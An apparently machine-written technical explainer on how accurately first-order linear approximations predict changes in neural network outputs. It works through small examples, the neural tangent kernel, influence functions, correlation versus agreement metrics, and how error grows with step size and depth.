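# How well first-order linear approximations predict function change in neural networks

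## What is a first-order approximation of a neural network?

A first-order approximation of a neural network is a prediction of how the network's output will change when the network, its input or its training data changes, using only derivatives taken at the starting point. It is also called linearization because the prediction is a linear function of the change, so doubling the change doubles the prediction. Researchers use these predictions to estimate what training will do to a model, how the model would differ without some of its training data, which internal values matter for an answer, and how the output responds to a different input. They can check each prediction against the actual change by running or retraining the altered network. The two sometimes agree to within a percent and sometimes differ in sign.

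### The network as a function

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers that encodes an image, a sentence or a measurement, and θ is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network computes its output in layers. A standard layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets called biases (which count as part of θ here), and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to every entry. Common activation functions are tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of the intermediate layers are called the network's activations.

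The last layer usually has no activation function. In a classifier or language model, its outputs are called logits, with one score for each class or vocabulary item. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer on a given example. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss.

The logits and the probabilities both have derivatives, so f can stand for either. Grosse points out in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Toronto, that the choice matters. The softmax is nonlinear, so a linear prediction of the logits followed by the exact softmax gives a different answer from a linear prediction of the probabilities, which can even fall below zero or above one.

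With f settled, the approximation comes from Taylor's theorem. Change the weights from θ to θ + Δ, and

f(x; θ + Δ) = f(x; θ) + J Δ + remainder.

Here Δ is the perturbation, or change to the weights, and f(x; θ) is the output before that change. J is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. The product J Δ is the predicted change in output, the actual change is f(x; θ + Δ) − f(x; θ), and the remainder is the actual change minus the predicted one. "Function change" means the actual change over a stated set of inputs, since a perturbation that barely affects the output on one input may change it greatly on another.

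If the function is differentiable at the starting point, Taylor's theorem guarantees that the remainder shrinks faster than Δ as Δ goes to zero. (ReLU isn't differentiable at zero, but its input is rarely exactly zero.) The theorem doesn't give the size of the error for the finite steps used in practice.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

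f(x; w, v) = v · tanh(w · x), with w = 0.5, v = 2 and x = 1.

The starting output is 2 · tanh(0.5) = 0.9242. The derivative with respect to w is v · x · (1 − tanh²(0.5)) = 1.5729, and the derivative with respect to v is tanh(0.5) = 0.4621. The Jacobian is the row (1.5729, 0.4621), and the predicted change in the output is 1.5729 · Δw + 0.4621 · Δv.

Now raise w and lower v by the same amount, and compare the prediction with the output of the altered network.

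| Δw | Δv | Predicted change | Actual change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01111 | 0.01096 | −0.00015 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1111 | 0.0962 | −0.0149 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5554 | 0.2182 | −0.3372 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.1108 | −0.0191 | −1.1299 |

The prediction is about 1.4 percent too large at the smallest step and about 16 percent too large at a step of 0.1. At a step of 1, the predicted change is a large increase, but the output falls slightly. Between the first two rows, the step grows tenfold and the remainder grows roughly a hundredfold.

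The error in this network is the sum of two parts. At the step of 0.1, about half of the remainder (−0.0074) arises because tanh curves, so it rises less between 0.5 and 0.6 than its slope at 0.5 implies. The other half (−0.0075) arises because the effects of the two weights multiply. The derivative for w is calculated with v at 2, but the step also lowers v to 1.9.

Weights in different layers still multiply each other when the activation function has no curvature. With leaky ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces joined at zero, the first-order approximation is exact if only the input changes and no unit crosses from one piece to the other. It is not exact when the weights of several layers change together. Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, describe it as exact whenever no unit crosses, although their expansion also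 covers joint weight changes. If a straight line replaces tanh in the small network, so that f = v · w · x, the step of 0.1 still leaves a remainder of Δv · Δw · x = −0.01.

Full-size models show the same contrast between small and large steps. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, predicted changes in a logit tracked the actual changes for update steps up to 0.01 but not at 0.1.

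### What the prediction costs

The Jacobian J of a real network is usually too large to write down. Grosse gives the example of an image classifier with millions of weights and 1,000 categories, whose Jacobian for a single image has billions of entries. Two procedures compute what people need from J without forming it.

The Jacobian-vector product computes J Δ for one chosen perturbation Δ. Software runs the network forwards and computes, alongside each intermediate value, the rate at which that value changes in the direction Δ. For the step of 0.1 in the small network, w · x changes by 0.1, so tanh(w · x) changes by 0.7864 · 0.1 = 0.0786. The output then changes by 2 · 0.0786 − 0.1 · 0.4621 = 0.1111, as in the table. One forward sweep predicts the change in every output, even when the network has thousands.

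The backward pass, or backpropagation, starts from a single scalar, such as one logit or the loss, and multiplies local derivatives back through the layers. In the small network, it starts with a derivative of 1 at the output. The derivative with respect to v is 0.4621. Along the other branch, the derivative with respect to the input of tanh is 2 · 0.7864 = 1.5729, which gives 1.5729 for w and 0.7864 for x. A single backward pass therefore gives the sensitivity of the output to both weights, the input and every value in between. To predict the effect of any perturbation, we multiply each change by its derivative and add the results.

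Either sweep takes only a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network. According to the documentation of JAX, a software library for computing derivatives, each takes about three times the arithmetic of one plain evaluation. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) cites typical running times of 1 to 3 evaluations for the forward sweep and 5 to 10 for the backward sweep, but notes that these depend heavily on the program. The backward sweep also needs more memory, because it has to store the network's intermediate values until it uses them. The full Jacobian, however, requires one forward sweep per weight or one backward sweep per output (*Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, 2015).

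First-order approximations save compute when there are many candidate perturbations. For a single known perturbation, running the altered network once gives the exact answer, so the approximation saves nothing. But measuring exactly how each of 100,000 activations affects one logit takes 100,000 runs, while the first-order estimates take one backward pass, which uses perhaps as much compute as ten runs. The gap is wider for training data, because finding the exact effect of deleting an example requires retraining the model without it. People accept the approximation error because computing the exact answers is often impractical. The linear form is also useful in theory because it turns a nonlinear system into one that can be solved by hand.

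### Four kinds of change

So far Δ has mostly been a change to the weights, but the same formula applies to any quantity the output depends on smoothly. J then contains the derivatives of the output with respect to that quantity.

Training and fine-tuning change a network's weights, and researchers linearize in the weights to predict or analyse the result. For instance, *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) applies the formula to one weight matrix of a pretrained model to design a more efficient form of fine-tuning.

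Changes to the training data reach the output indirectly, through the weights that training arrives at, so the calculation has two links. The first estimates how the best weights shift when the data change:

Δθ ≈ −H⁻¹ · (change in the gradient of the training loss),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The second link is the familiar J Δθ. This is the method of influence functions, and its purpose is to trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it. As Grosse presents it, the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that H is invertible there. These are assumptions about the training run, and a small perturbation does nothing to secure them.

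Researchers change internal activations to find which parts of a network matter for a particular output. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) writes the expansion for a single neuron in a language model, where f is the probability of an output word.

Changes to the input show which pixels or words an output is sensitive to, and how noise in the input affects the output. To track this noise, Adams and Venturi use a single expansion in both the input and the weights. If the errors in both are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the linearized output is also Gaussian, with covariance J Σ Jᵀ (ᵀ marks the transpose), so its distribution can be computed without sampling thousands of perturbed networks.

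### The linearized network and the neural tangent kernel

A prediction for one perturbation becomes a model in its own right if one fixes the Jacobian at some starting weights θ₀ and lets the weights move freely:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + J₀(x) (θ − θ₀).

This is the linearized network. It is linear in the weights but generally not in the input. For the small network with θ₀ = (0.5, 2) it is

f_lin(x; w, v) = 2 tanh(0.5x) + 2x (1 − tanh²(0.5x)) (w − 0.5) + tanh(0.5x) (v − 2),

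which is still a curve in x. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the linearized model as a mathematical comparison system, which nobody means to train for practical use. Its value is that its training is solvable. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, write down its outputs at every moment of training under a squared-error loss, without running gradient descent at all.

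Their solution depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. For two inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ.

When the network has one output, K(x, x′) is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x′. It is large and positive when a weight change that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x.

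The kernel appears as soon as one asks what a step of gradient descent does to the outputs. Gradient descent moves the weights a short way against the gradient of the loss. Write η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, and gᵢ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at training point xᵢ. Then

Δθ = −η Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀ gᵢ,

f(x; θ + Δθ) − f(x; θ) ≈ J(x) Δθ = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) gᵢ.

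The first line defines the step for a loss summed over the training points, and the second multiplies it by the Jacobian at x. To first order, the output at x changes by a sum of the training points' loss gradients, each weighted by the kernel between that point and x. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the same sum in continuous time. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) derives a version for a language model's log-probabilities, with a leftover term that grows as η².

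We can check the formula on the small network. Suppose it has one training point, x′ = 2, with target 1 and loss ½(f − 1)². Its output there is 1.5232, so g = 0.5232. The derivatives at x′ = 2 are 1.6799 for w and 0.7616 for v, so the kernel between x = 1 and x′ = 2 is 1.5729 · 1.6799 + 0.4621 · 0.7616 = 2.994. With η = 0.01, the predicted change at x = 1, a point outside the training set, is −0.01 · 2.994 · 0.5232 = −0.01567. Taking the step and rerunning the network gives a change of −0.01569.

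That step slightly changes the derivatives, and so the kernel. Jacot and colleagues showed that the kernel of a finite network varies during training but stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, under a particular scaling of the weights. Networks close to that limit undergo lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the Jacobian hardly changes and the linearized network stays close to the real one throughout. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* objects that with a frozen kernel nothing that happens inside the network during training can affect the outcome, and that this can't be central to deep learning. How far a network of practical size departs from its linearization has to be measured.

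## How is a predicted change compared with the actual change?

Researchers compare two lists of numbers, the predicted changes p = (p₁, …, pₙ) and the actual changes a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The lists may cover many outputs after one perturbation, such as every logit on every test image after one training run, or many perturbations of the same network, such as the effect on one logit of replacing each of 10,000 activations in turn. Researchers then condense the two lists into one or two summary numbers. The usual summary numbers measure different things, so a prediction that is perfect by one can be useless by another.

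### The measures

Relative error is the length of the remainder, a − p, divided by the length of the actual change, a. It is written ‖a − p‖ / ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 100 percent for a prediction that nothing changes, and it has no upper limit. Every kind of disagreement raises it, so a reader can't tell from relative error alone which kind is present. Because the entries are squared, a few large ones can outweigh the rest.

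Cosine similarity, c = p · a / (‖p‖ ‖a‖), is the cosine of the angle between the lists of predicted changes p and actual changes a, treated as vectors. It ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't measure size, since multiplying every prediction by ten leaves it unchanged. Pearson correlation, r, is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean from its entries, so it is also unaffected by a constant offset between the lists. Spearman rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the entries.

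Many papers instead fit a straight line by least squares, a ≈ m + b · p, and report its slope b together with R², the share of the variance in the actual changes that the line accounts for. A perfect prediction has a slope of 1 and an intercept m of 0. The slope doesn't measure the intercept or the scatter around the line. For a fitted line, R² equals r², so like r it is insensitive to the scale and offset of the predictions. Some software uses R² for 1 − Σ(aᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)², where ā is the mean actual change. This version compares the raw predictions with the actual changes without fitting a line, and it can be negative.

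Sign agreement is the share of entries for which the predicted and actual changes have the same sign. An entry that barely changes counts as much as the one that changes most.

| Predicted | Actual | Pearson | Spearman | Cosine | Slope | Sign agreement | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | (2, 4, 6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | (−9, −8, −7, −6) | 1 | 1 | −0.84 | 1 | 0% | 132% |
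| (1, 2, 3, 4, 100) | (4, 3, 2, 1, 100) | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 100% | 4.5% |

In the top row, every prediction is half the actual change. Both correlations, the cosine and the fitted R² are perfect, but the R² of the raw predictions is −0.5. In the middle row, the predictions are all too high by 10 and have the wrong sign, yet both correlations are 1. In the bottom row, the Pearson correlation is 0.999 because of one large entry, even though the predictions rank the other four entries in reverse order. The relative error is only 4.5 percent, so the prediction is good for estimating the total change, but it is useless for finding the second most important entry, because the entry with the second-largest predicted change has the smallest actual change.

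People who compare measuring instruments or human raters have the same problem. *From a glimpse into the key aspects of calibration and correlation*, a paper on chemical analysis, warns that the correlation coefficient r measures only how close the points lie to a line and gives no information about agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends the Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between two measurements against their mean. For a neural network, the plot shows the remainder against the average of the predicted and actual change. A systematic error then appears as a shift or a tilt in the points.

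Some researchers who work on neural networks still confuse correlation with agreement. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested attribution patching on two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Attribution patching uses gradients to predict how the output would change if an internal activation took the value it has on a different input. For GR00T, they found a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972 between predicted and actual effects, and concluded that the predictions closely match the actual effects in both magnitude and order. The Spearman correlation supports the claim about order, but the Pearson correlation does not show that the magnitudes match, because it would be 0.946 even if every prediction were a hundred times too small. The accompanying p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁸, only rules out a correlation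 of zero.

For π0.5, the Pearson correlation was only 0.089 and the Spearman correlation 0.097. Leaving out instructions with reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251 but the Pearson correlation only to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi take this as a sign that the predictions still miss the magnitude, but neither correlation can show that. Their individual comparisons are more informative. In several layers of π0.5, the predicted effect of reversing a direction was slightly positive, at most 0.0013, while the actual effect was strongly negative.

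### How much error a cosine allows

A cosine of 0.8 sounds high. To see how much error it allows, suppose we may multiply the prediction by whatever factor s makes the error smallest. The squared error is

‖a − s p‖² = ‖a‖² − 2s (p · a) + s² ‖p‖².

This is smallest at s = (p · a) / ‖p‖², and putting that value back gives

‖a‖² − (p · a)² / ‖p‖² = ‖a‖² (1 − c²).

If c is the cosine between the predicted and actual changes, the relative error after the best possible rescaling of the prediction is √(1 − c²). At c = 0.8 the error is 0.6, so 60 percent of the norm of the actual change remains unexplained. This is 36 percent of the squared norm, the usual basis for statements about explained variance. The unexplained share of the norm is 44 percent at c = 0.9, 31 percent at 0.95 and 14 percent at 0.99. An error of 10 percent requires a cosine of about 0.995.

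Without rescaling, the error also depends on the ratio of the lengths, k = ‖p‖ / ‖a‖:

(relative error)² = (1 − c²) + (k − c)².

When the cosine between the predicted and actual changes is 0.8, a prediction of the right length has a relative error of 63 percent. A prediction twice as long as the actual change has an error of 134 percent, which is worse than the 100 percent error from predicting no change. In *Taylorized Training*, Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020) treat cosines above 0.8 between logit changes as fine agreement for their higher-order approximations, but a cosine near 0.8 can still come with errors this large.

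### Why a slope below 1 need not mean overestimation

When the fitted slope is 0.5, it is tempting to conclude that the predictions are twice as large as they should be. The least-squares slope is the covariance of the two lists divided by the variance of the predictions. Since the covariance is r · s_p · s_a, where s_p and s_a are the standard deviations of the predicted and actual changes,

b = r · s_a / s_p.

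A slope of 0.5 can mean that the actual changes are half as spread out as the predictions, or that the two have the same spread and correlate at 0.5.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared predicted and actual effects for the connections inside a small language model. The paper reports an R² of 0.27 and a slope of 0.531, and concludes that attribution patching makes effects look twice as important as they are. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.531 / 0.52, or about 1.02. The predicted and actual effects have almost the same spread, and the slope is low because the correlation is weak. Fitting the line in the other direction would give a slope of 0.27 / 0.531 = 0.51, and by the same reasoning the predictions would be half as large as they should be.

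Syed and colleagues have direct evidence that the linear approximation overestimates the change, but only for a few outlying connections. When they moved each activation gradually from its original value to the replacement, the effect levelled off along the way, so extrapolating from the initial slope gave too large an estimate.

*Dynamics Reveals Structure* tests linear predictions on Qwen3-4B by moving one layer's weights along the gradient of the target logit for each of 100 factual prompts, then fitting a line to the actual and predicted changes across the prompts. At a step size of 0.01, the slope was 0.89 and R² was 0.98, so the correlation was 0.99 and the actual changes had about 90 percent of the spread of the predicted ones. At 0.1, the slope fell to 0.21 and R² to 0.19, which implies a correlation of 0.44 and about half the spread. The low slope at the larger step therefore reflects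 both a weaker correlation and a smaller spread in the actual changes. Comparing the lengths ‖p‖ and ‖a‖, or the median sizes of the entries, is a simpler and more direct check for overestimation.

### Choices that change the score

A linear approximation can predict the effect of a perturbation well for one output and badly for another. For example, a two-class classifier can compute the probability of the right class as 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a single logit. If a perturbation lowers z from 4 to −2, and the linear approximation predicts that change exactly, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.119, a drop of 0.863. A linear approximation of the probability predicts a drop of only 0.106, because the probability curve is nearly flat at z = 4. The loss, −log of the probability, rises by 2.11 against a predicted 0.11. The relative error is zero for the logit, 88 percent for the probability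 and 95 percent for the loss.

The choice of quantity can also affect whether the predicted change is too large or too small. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, predicted how removing groups of training examples would change three quantities: a test prediction, the loss on a test example and the loss on the removed examples. The predicted changes were generally too small, except when removing a group lowered the test loss. A likely reason for the exception is that the loss flattens as it approaches zero, so a linear approximation overestimates the decrease.

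The method fails completely for some outputs, such as KL divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence is zero before any perturbation and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The first-order prediction is therefore "no change" for every perturbation. Syed and colleagues avoided KL divergence for this reason and used quantities such as the difference between two logits.

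Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a shared shift can dominate the comparison without affecting the classifier. For example, if the predicted changes for three classes are (10, 11, 9) and the actual changes are (10, 9, 11), the cosine is 0.987. Subtracting the mean of 10 from each gives (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), with a cosine of −1. Bai and colleagues subtract the mean logit of each example before computing the cosine.

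Mixing perturbations of different sizes tends to raise the correlation. Suppose three small perturbations have predicted effects (1, 2, 3) and actual effects (3, 2, 1), and three large ones have predicted effects (11, 12, 13) and actual effects (13, 12, 11). The correlation within each set is −1, but over all six it is 0.95. *A Nondestructive Indirect Approach to Long-Term Wood Moisture Monitoring*, a paper on sensors, repeats a general warning from the statisticians Bland and Altman that two methods of measuring the same quantity should correlate well whenever the samples vary widely, so a high correlation need not mean good agreement.

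Koh and colleagues pooled groups that made up between 0.25 and 25 percent of the training data and found Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Some of that correlation may come from group size alone, since removing more data usually changes a model more. Size doesn't determine the sign of an effect, though, so it probably doesn't explain all of the correlation. To account for size, an evaluation can report the correlation separately for each size, as *Dynamics Reveals Structure* does for its step sizes, and score a baseline that uses only the size of the perturbation. A gradient method that only matches this baseline adds no predictive value, however high its correlation. The baseline's strength depends on the task. In a case study by Koh and colleagues on text about chemicals and diseases, where each group held the examples labelled by one automatic rule, a group's influence correlated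 with its number of examples. In another, on sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, it did not.

Averaging over examples can hide errors that cancel. If an intervention changes the output by +3 on one prompt and −1 on another, and the predictions are −1 and +3, both averages are +1, even though each prediction has the wrong sign. Syed and colleagues average their scores over pairs of prompts, which is suitable for finding which connections matter for a task in general but does not test the prediction on any single prompt. Another option is to measure accuracy on each example and then average the results. The linear datamodeling score, a common measure for methods that trace outputs to training data, does this by averaging Spearman correlations computed separately for each example.

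Rounding error distorts the measured change when a perturbation is very small, because that change is the difference between two nearly equal outputs, each stored with limited precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A logit of 20 that should rise by 0.01 therefore stays at 20, and a correct prediction looks wrong. In the 32-bit format, the spacing is about 0.000002. As the step shrinks, the measured error often falls and then rises again because of rounding. This might explain why the slope in *Dynamics Reveals Structure* was 0.97 at the smallest step size, 0.00001, and 1.00 at a step ten times larger, although the paper doesn't investigate this.

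### Same displacement or separate training

When the perturbation is a whole training run, there are two ways to make the comparison. In both, training moves the real network's parameters from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. The same-displacement test compares the actual change f(x; θ₀ + Δ) − f(x; θ₀) with the linear prediction J₀(x) Δ. The separate-training test also trains the linearized network from θ₀, which leads to a different displacement Δ_lin, and compares the outputs f(x; θ₀ + Δ) and f_lin(x; θ₀ + Δ_lin).

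A network can pass either test and fail the other. One example is the network v · tanh(w · x), with v fixed at 2 and w trained from 0.5 on the single input x = 1 with a target of 1.5. The real network reaches the target at w = 0.973. For that displacement, the predicted change is 0.744 and the actual change is 0.576, a relative error of 29 percent. The linearized network also reaches 1.5, but at w = 0.866, so the two trained models agree exactly on the training input despite the large error in the same-displacement test.

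Agreement on training inputs is weak evidence that the linear approximation is accurate, because any two models that fit the targets will agree there. The real and linearized networks both fit the target of 1.5 at x = 1, but at x = 2 the real network gives 1.92 and the linearized one gives 2.14, which the real network can't produce because its output stays below 2. If the real network uses the linearized network's trained weight, w = 0.866, it gives 1.40 at x = 1 instead of 1.5.

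*Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) describes the same failure in practice. The method linearizes a trained network and solves for the weight change that most improves the linearized model. The linearized model's loss falls steadily along that direction, but the real network's loss falls only slightly, within a narrow range of very small steps, and then departs from the prediction. The method therefore keeps the network's original weights and uses the corrected linearized model to make predictions.

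The opposite failure occurs when the small network's target is lowered to 1 and the learning rate is 0.82. The real network settles at w = 0.549, and the first-order prediction for that displacement is off by only 2.4 percent. The linearized network, trained at the same rate, diverges. Each step multiplies its distance from the target by 1 − 0.82 · 1.573² = −1.03, so its output overshoots the target by more each time. In the real network, the slope falls by about 5 percent on the way to the target, from 1.573 to 1.5. The factor there is 1 − 0.82 · 1.5² = −0.85, so the overshoots shrink and training converges.

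Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, ran both kinds of comparison on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned a model separately on eight image-classification tasks, then combined the eight weight changes into one model by adding them. In the ViT-B/32 version, this raised average accuracy from 48.4 percent before fine-tuning to 71.4 percent. Applying the same weight changes to the linearized model gave 57.1 percent. Using weight changes from fine-tuning the linearized model instead gave 76.5 percent.

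Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tuned a scaling factor for the summed weight changes separately for each model, so the 57.1 percent does not come from exactly the same displacement as the real network's result. But on single tasks, without that factor, the linearized model was also significantly less accurate than the real one. The difference between 57.1 and 76.5 percent arises because training adapts the weights to the model being trained. The real network's weight change relies on higher-order terms that the linearized model lacks, while training the linearized model directly produces a change that works without them. The linearized model trained this way is a better classifier than the real network, but its 76.5 percent is still about 5 points off as a prediction of the real network's 71.4 percent.

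### Which measure for which use

To choose which of 10,000 activations to examine closely, a researcher needs only their order. Spearman correlation measures how well the predicted order matches the actual one, but it gives as much weight to the thousands of activations that hardly matter as to the few that do. It is often better to count how many of the true top candidates the prediction also ranks at the top. Syed and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring connections. Despite the R² of 0.27, their method recovered the parts of a network that earlier studies had identified better overall than a slower method that measures effects exactly. Running the slower method on the remaining connections improved the result further.

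To estimate how large an effect will be, we need the relative error, the ratio of the predicted change's length to the actual change's length, and the sign agreement. Koh and colleagues found rank correlations high enough for choosing which group of training data to investigate, but the predictions' absolute and relative errors were often too large for forecasting how much the loss would rise. If the predictions are off by a roughly constant factor, a few exact runs are enough to estimate that factor and correct for it. After the correction, the relative error is still at least √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes.

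Replacing the network with its linearization is the most demanding use of the approximation. The same-displacement test applies if the weight change will come from training the real network, and the separate-training test applies if the linearized network will itself be trained. Both tests should use inputs that were not in the training set and report the relative error of the logits with their means removed. Accuracy is worth reporting too, but it can't replace the error, because two models can have the same accuracy and still make mistakes on different inputs.

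## Why does the error grow with the size of the change and with depth?

A first-order approximation goes wrong because the derivatives change between the starting point and the end point. Take a single output f and move the weights in a straight line from θ to θ + Δ. The approximation uses the starting slope for the whole path. The real slope changes along the way, at a rate that depends on the Hessian H, which here means the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Adding up those changes in slope gives the remainder exactly:

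remainder = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Δᵀ H(θ + tΔ) Δ dt.

The factor 1 − t appears because a change of slope early on the path affects all of the path that follows. If M is the largest curvature in any direction at any point on the path, then

|remainder| ≤ ½ M ‖Δ‖².

For the small network v · tanh(w · x) with w = 0.5, v = 2 and x = 1, M is about 1.80. Raising w by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 gives ‖Δ‖² = 0.02, a bound of 0.018 and a remainder of magnitude 0.015. If both weights instead change by 1 in the same directions, the bound is 1.80 and the remainder's magnitude is 1.13. The predicted change grows in proportion to the step and the bound grows with the square of the step, so the relative error grows roughly in proportion to the step while the step is small.

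The bound covers the worst direction, and the remainder can be much smaller in other directions. For example, the small network is linear in v, so changing v alone leaves no remainder, however large the change.

### Why changes in many layers multiply

A network of L layers with no activation functions outputs the matrix product W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁ x. Scaling every weight matrix by 1 + ε multiplies the output by (1 + ε)^L, so the actual relative change is (1 + ε)^L − 1. The first-order prediction adds the separate effects of the layers, which gives Lε. For ε = 0.01, the two compare as follows.

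| Layers | Predicted change | Actual change | Error as a share of the actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.645 | 22% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.705 | 41% |

The second-order term is ε² times the number of pairs of layers. A network of 10 layers has 45 pairs, which makes this term 0.0045, while a network of 100 layers has 4,950 pairs, which makes it 0.495. The other 0.21 of the error at 100 layers comes from groups of three or more layers.

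This error barely lowers the correlation between predicted and actual changes. For L = 100 and five equally spaced values of ε from 0.002 to 0.01, the predictions range from 0.2 to 1.0 and the actual changes from 0.22 to 1.70. The Pearson correlation is 0.993, even though every prediction is too small and the relative error over the five is 37 percent.

As with v · w · x, the prediction is exact at any depth if only x or a single weight matrix changes. The error appears only when several layers change together, so a network that is linear in its input is generally not linear in its weights.

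The error is large here because all the layer changes move the output in the same direction. If half of the 100 layers grow by 1 percent and the other half shrink by 1 percent, the linear approximation predicts no change, and the output shrinks by only 0.5 percent. Training tends to produce changes that reinforce each other because gradient descent changes every layer to lower the same loss.

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, extend this reasoning to matrices and activation functions. They start from the network a · b · x and show that its relative change is at most

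(1 + |Δa|/|a|) (1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1.

For a network of L layers, the theorem has one such factor per layer, with matrix norms in place of absolute values. If every layer changes by the same relative amount η, the expression becomes (1 + η)^L − 1, as in the scaling example. A similar product bounds the change in the Jacobian from any hidden layer to the output. This second bound is more relevant to linearization, because the linear prediction fails when the Jacobian changes.

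The theorem also multiplies the product by (κ²β/α)^L. α and β are the smallest and largest factors by which the activation function may stretch a vector or the difference between two vectors, and κ is a cap on each matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. With α = β and κ = 2, this factor passes a million at ten layers. Plain ReLU doesn't meet the conditions, since it sends every negative number to zero. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing the shape of the growth than for setting a numerical limit. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this by dropping the extra factor and treating the rest as a modelling assumption. Under that assumption, a step along the negative gradient is guaranteed to lower the loss if every layer changes by less than 2^(1/L) − 1 of its size, which is 41 percent for 2 layers, 4.4 percent for 16 and 0.7 percent for 100.

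Bernstein and colleagues trained a 2-layer and a 16-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They froze each network at ten points during training, moved all its weight matrices along the gradient by various relative amounts, and recorded the loss and the change in the first layer's gradient. Both grew almost exponentially with the size of the move in the 16-layer network, but much more slowly in the 2-layer network. The comparison covers only two networks and tracks the gradient of the loss, which also depends on the curvature of the loss function. The results still agree with the product formula, and researchers have also found that influence estimates are less accurate in deeper networks.

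Depth may matter less in other architectures. Bernstein and colleagues built a training algorithm that changes every layer by a fixed relative amount. Plain networks needed smaller changes as they got deeper, but 1 percent worked best on all four standard benchmarks, which used more elaborate networks. They tentatively suggest that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make a network effectively shallower.

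*Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (Patil, Fallin and colleagues, 2026) derives a guaranteed limit on the remainder for fully connected networks that control physical systems, where engineers need to prove stability. The paper bounds each block of the Hessian by products of the norms of the weight matrices, adds up the blocks, and multiplies the sum by half the squared length of the weight change. The result grows with the square of the input's size, and very fast with depth. For ten hidden layers with norms of 2 and activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1, one term alone contains a factor of 2¹⁹, or about 520,000.

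As printed, the formula can also be too small when a layer's norm is below 1, because it keeps that layer's norm as a factor even though differentiating with respect to the layer removes it. For example, the second derivative of v · w · x with respect to v and w is x, but the corresponding term in the formula is v · x.

### ReLU networks and units that switch

In ReLU networks, the error in predicting the effect of an input change comes instead from units switching between passing their input on and outputting zero. As long as no unit switches, each one multiplies its input by a fixed 1 or 0, so the network's output is a linear function of x plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive units form an activation region. Within a region, the first-order prediction is exact, however deep the network.

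A two-unit example shows what happens at the boundary:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1).

The slope is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and −1 beyond x = 1. From x = 0.9, a step of 0.05 raises the output by 0.05, as the linear approximation predicts. For a step of 0.3, the approximation predicts a rise of 0.3, but the second unit switches on at x = 1 and the output ends 0.1 below where it started. The remainder of −0.4 is the change in slope, −2, times the distance travelled after the switch, 0.2. When several units switch in a single-hidden-layer network, the remainder is the sum of one such term for each unit.

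The second and all higher derivatives at x = 0.9 are zero, so a second-order correction would not change the prediction. More generally, second derivatives with respect to the input capture none of the error in a ReLU network, because they describe only the region around the starting point and the error comes from outside it. The remainder bound doesn't apply either, since it requires second derivatives to exist along the whole path. For the same reason, Patil and colleagues exclude exact ReLU and cover only smooth approximations to it. Those approximations have large curvature near zero and almost none elsewhere, so second derivatives at the starting point can also miss a switch some distance away.

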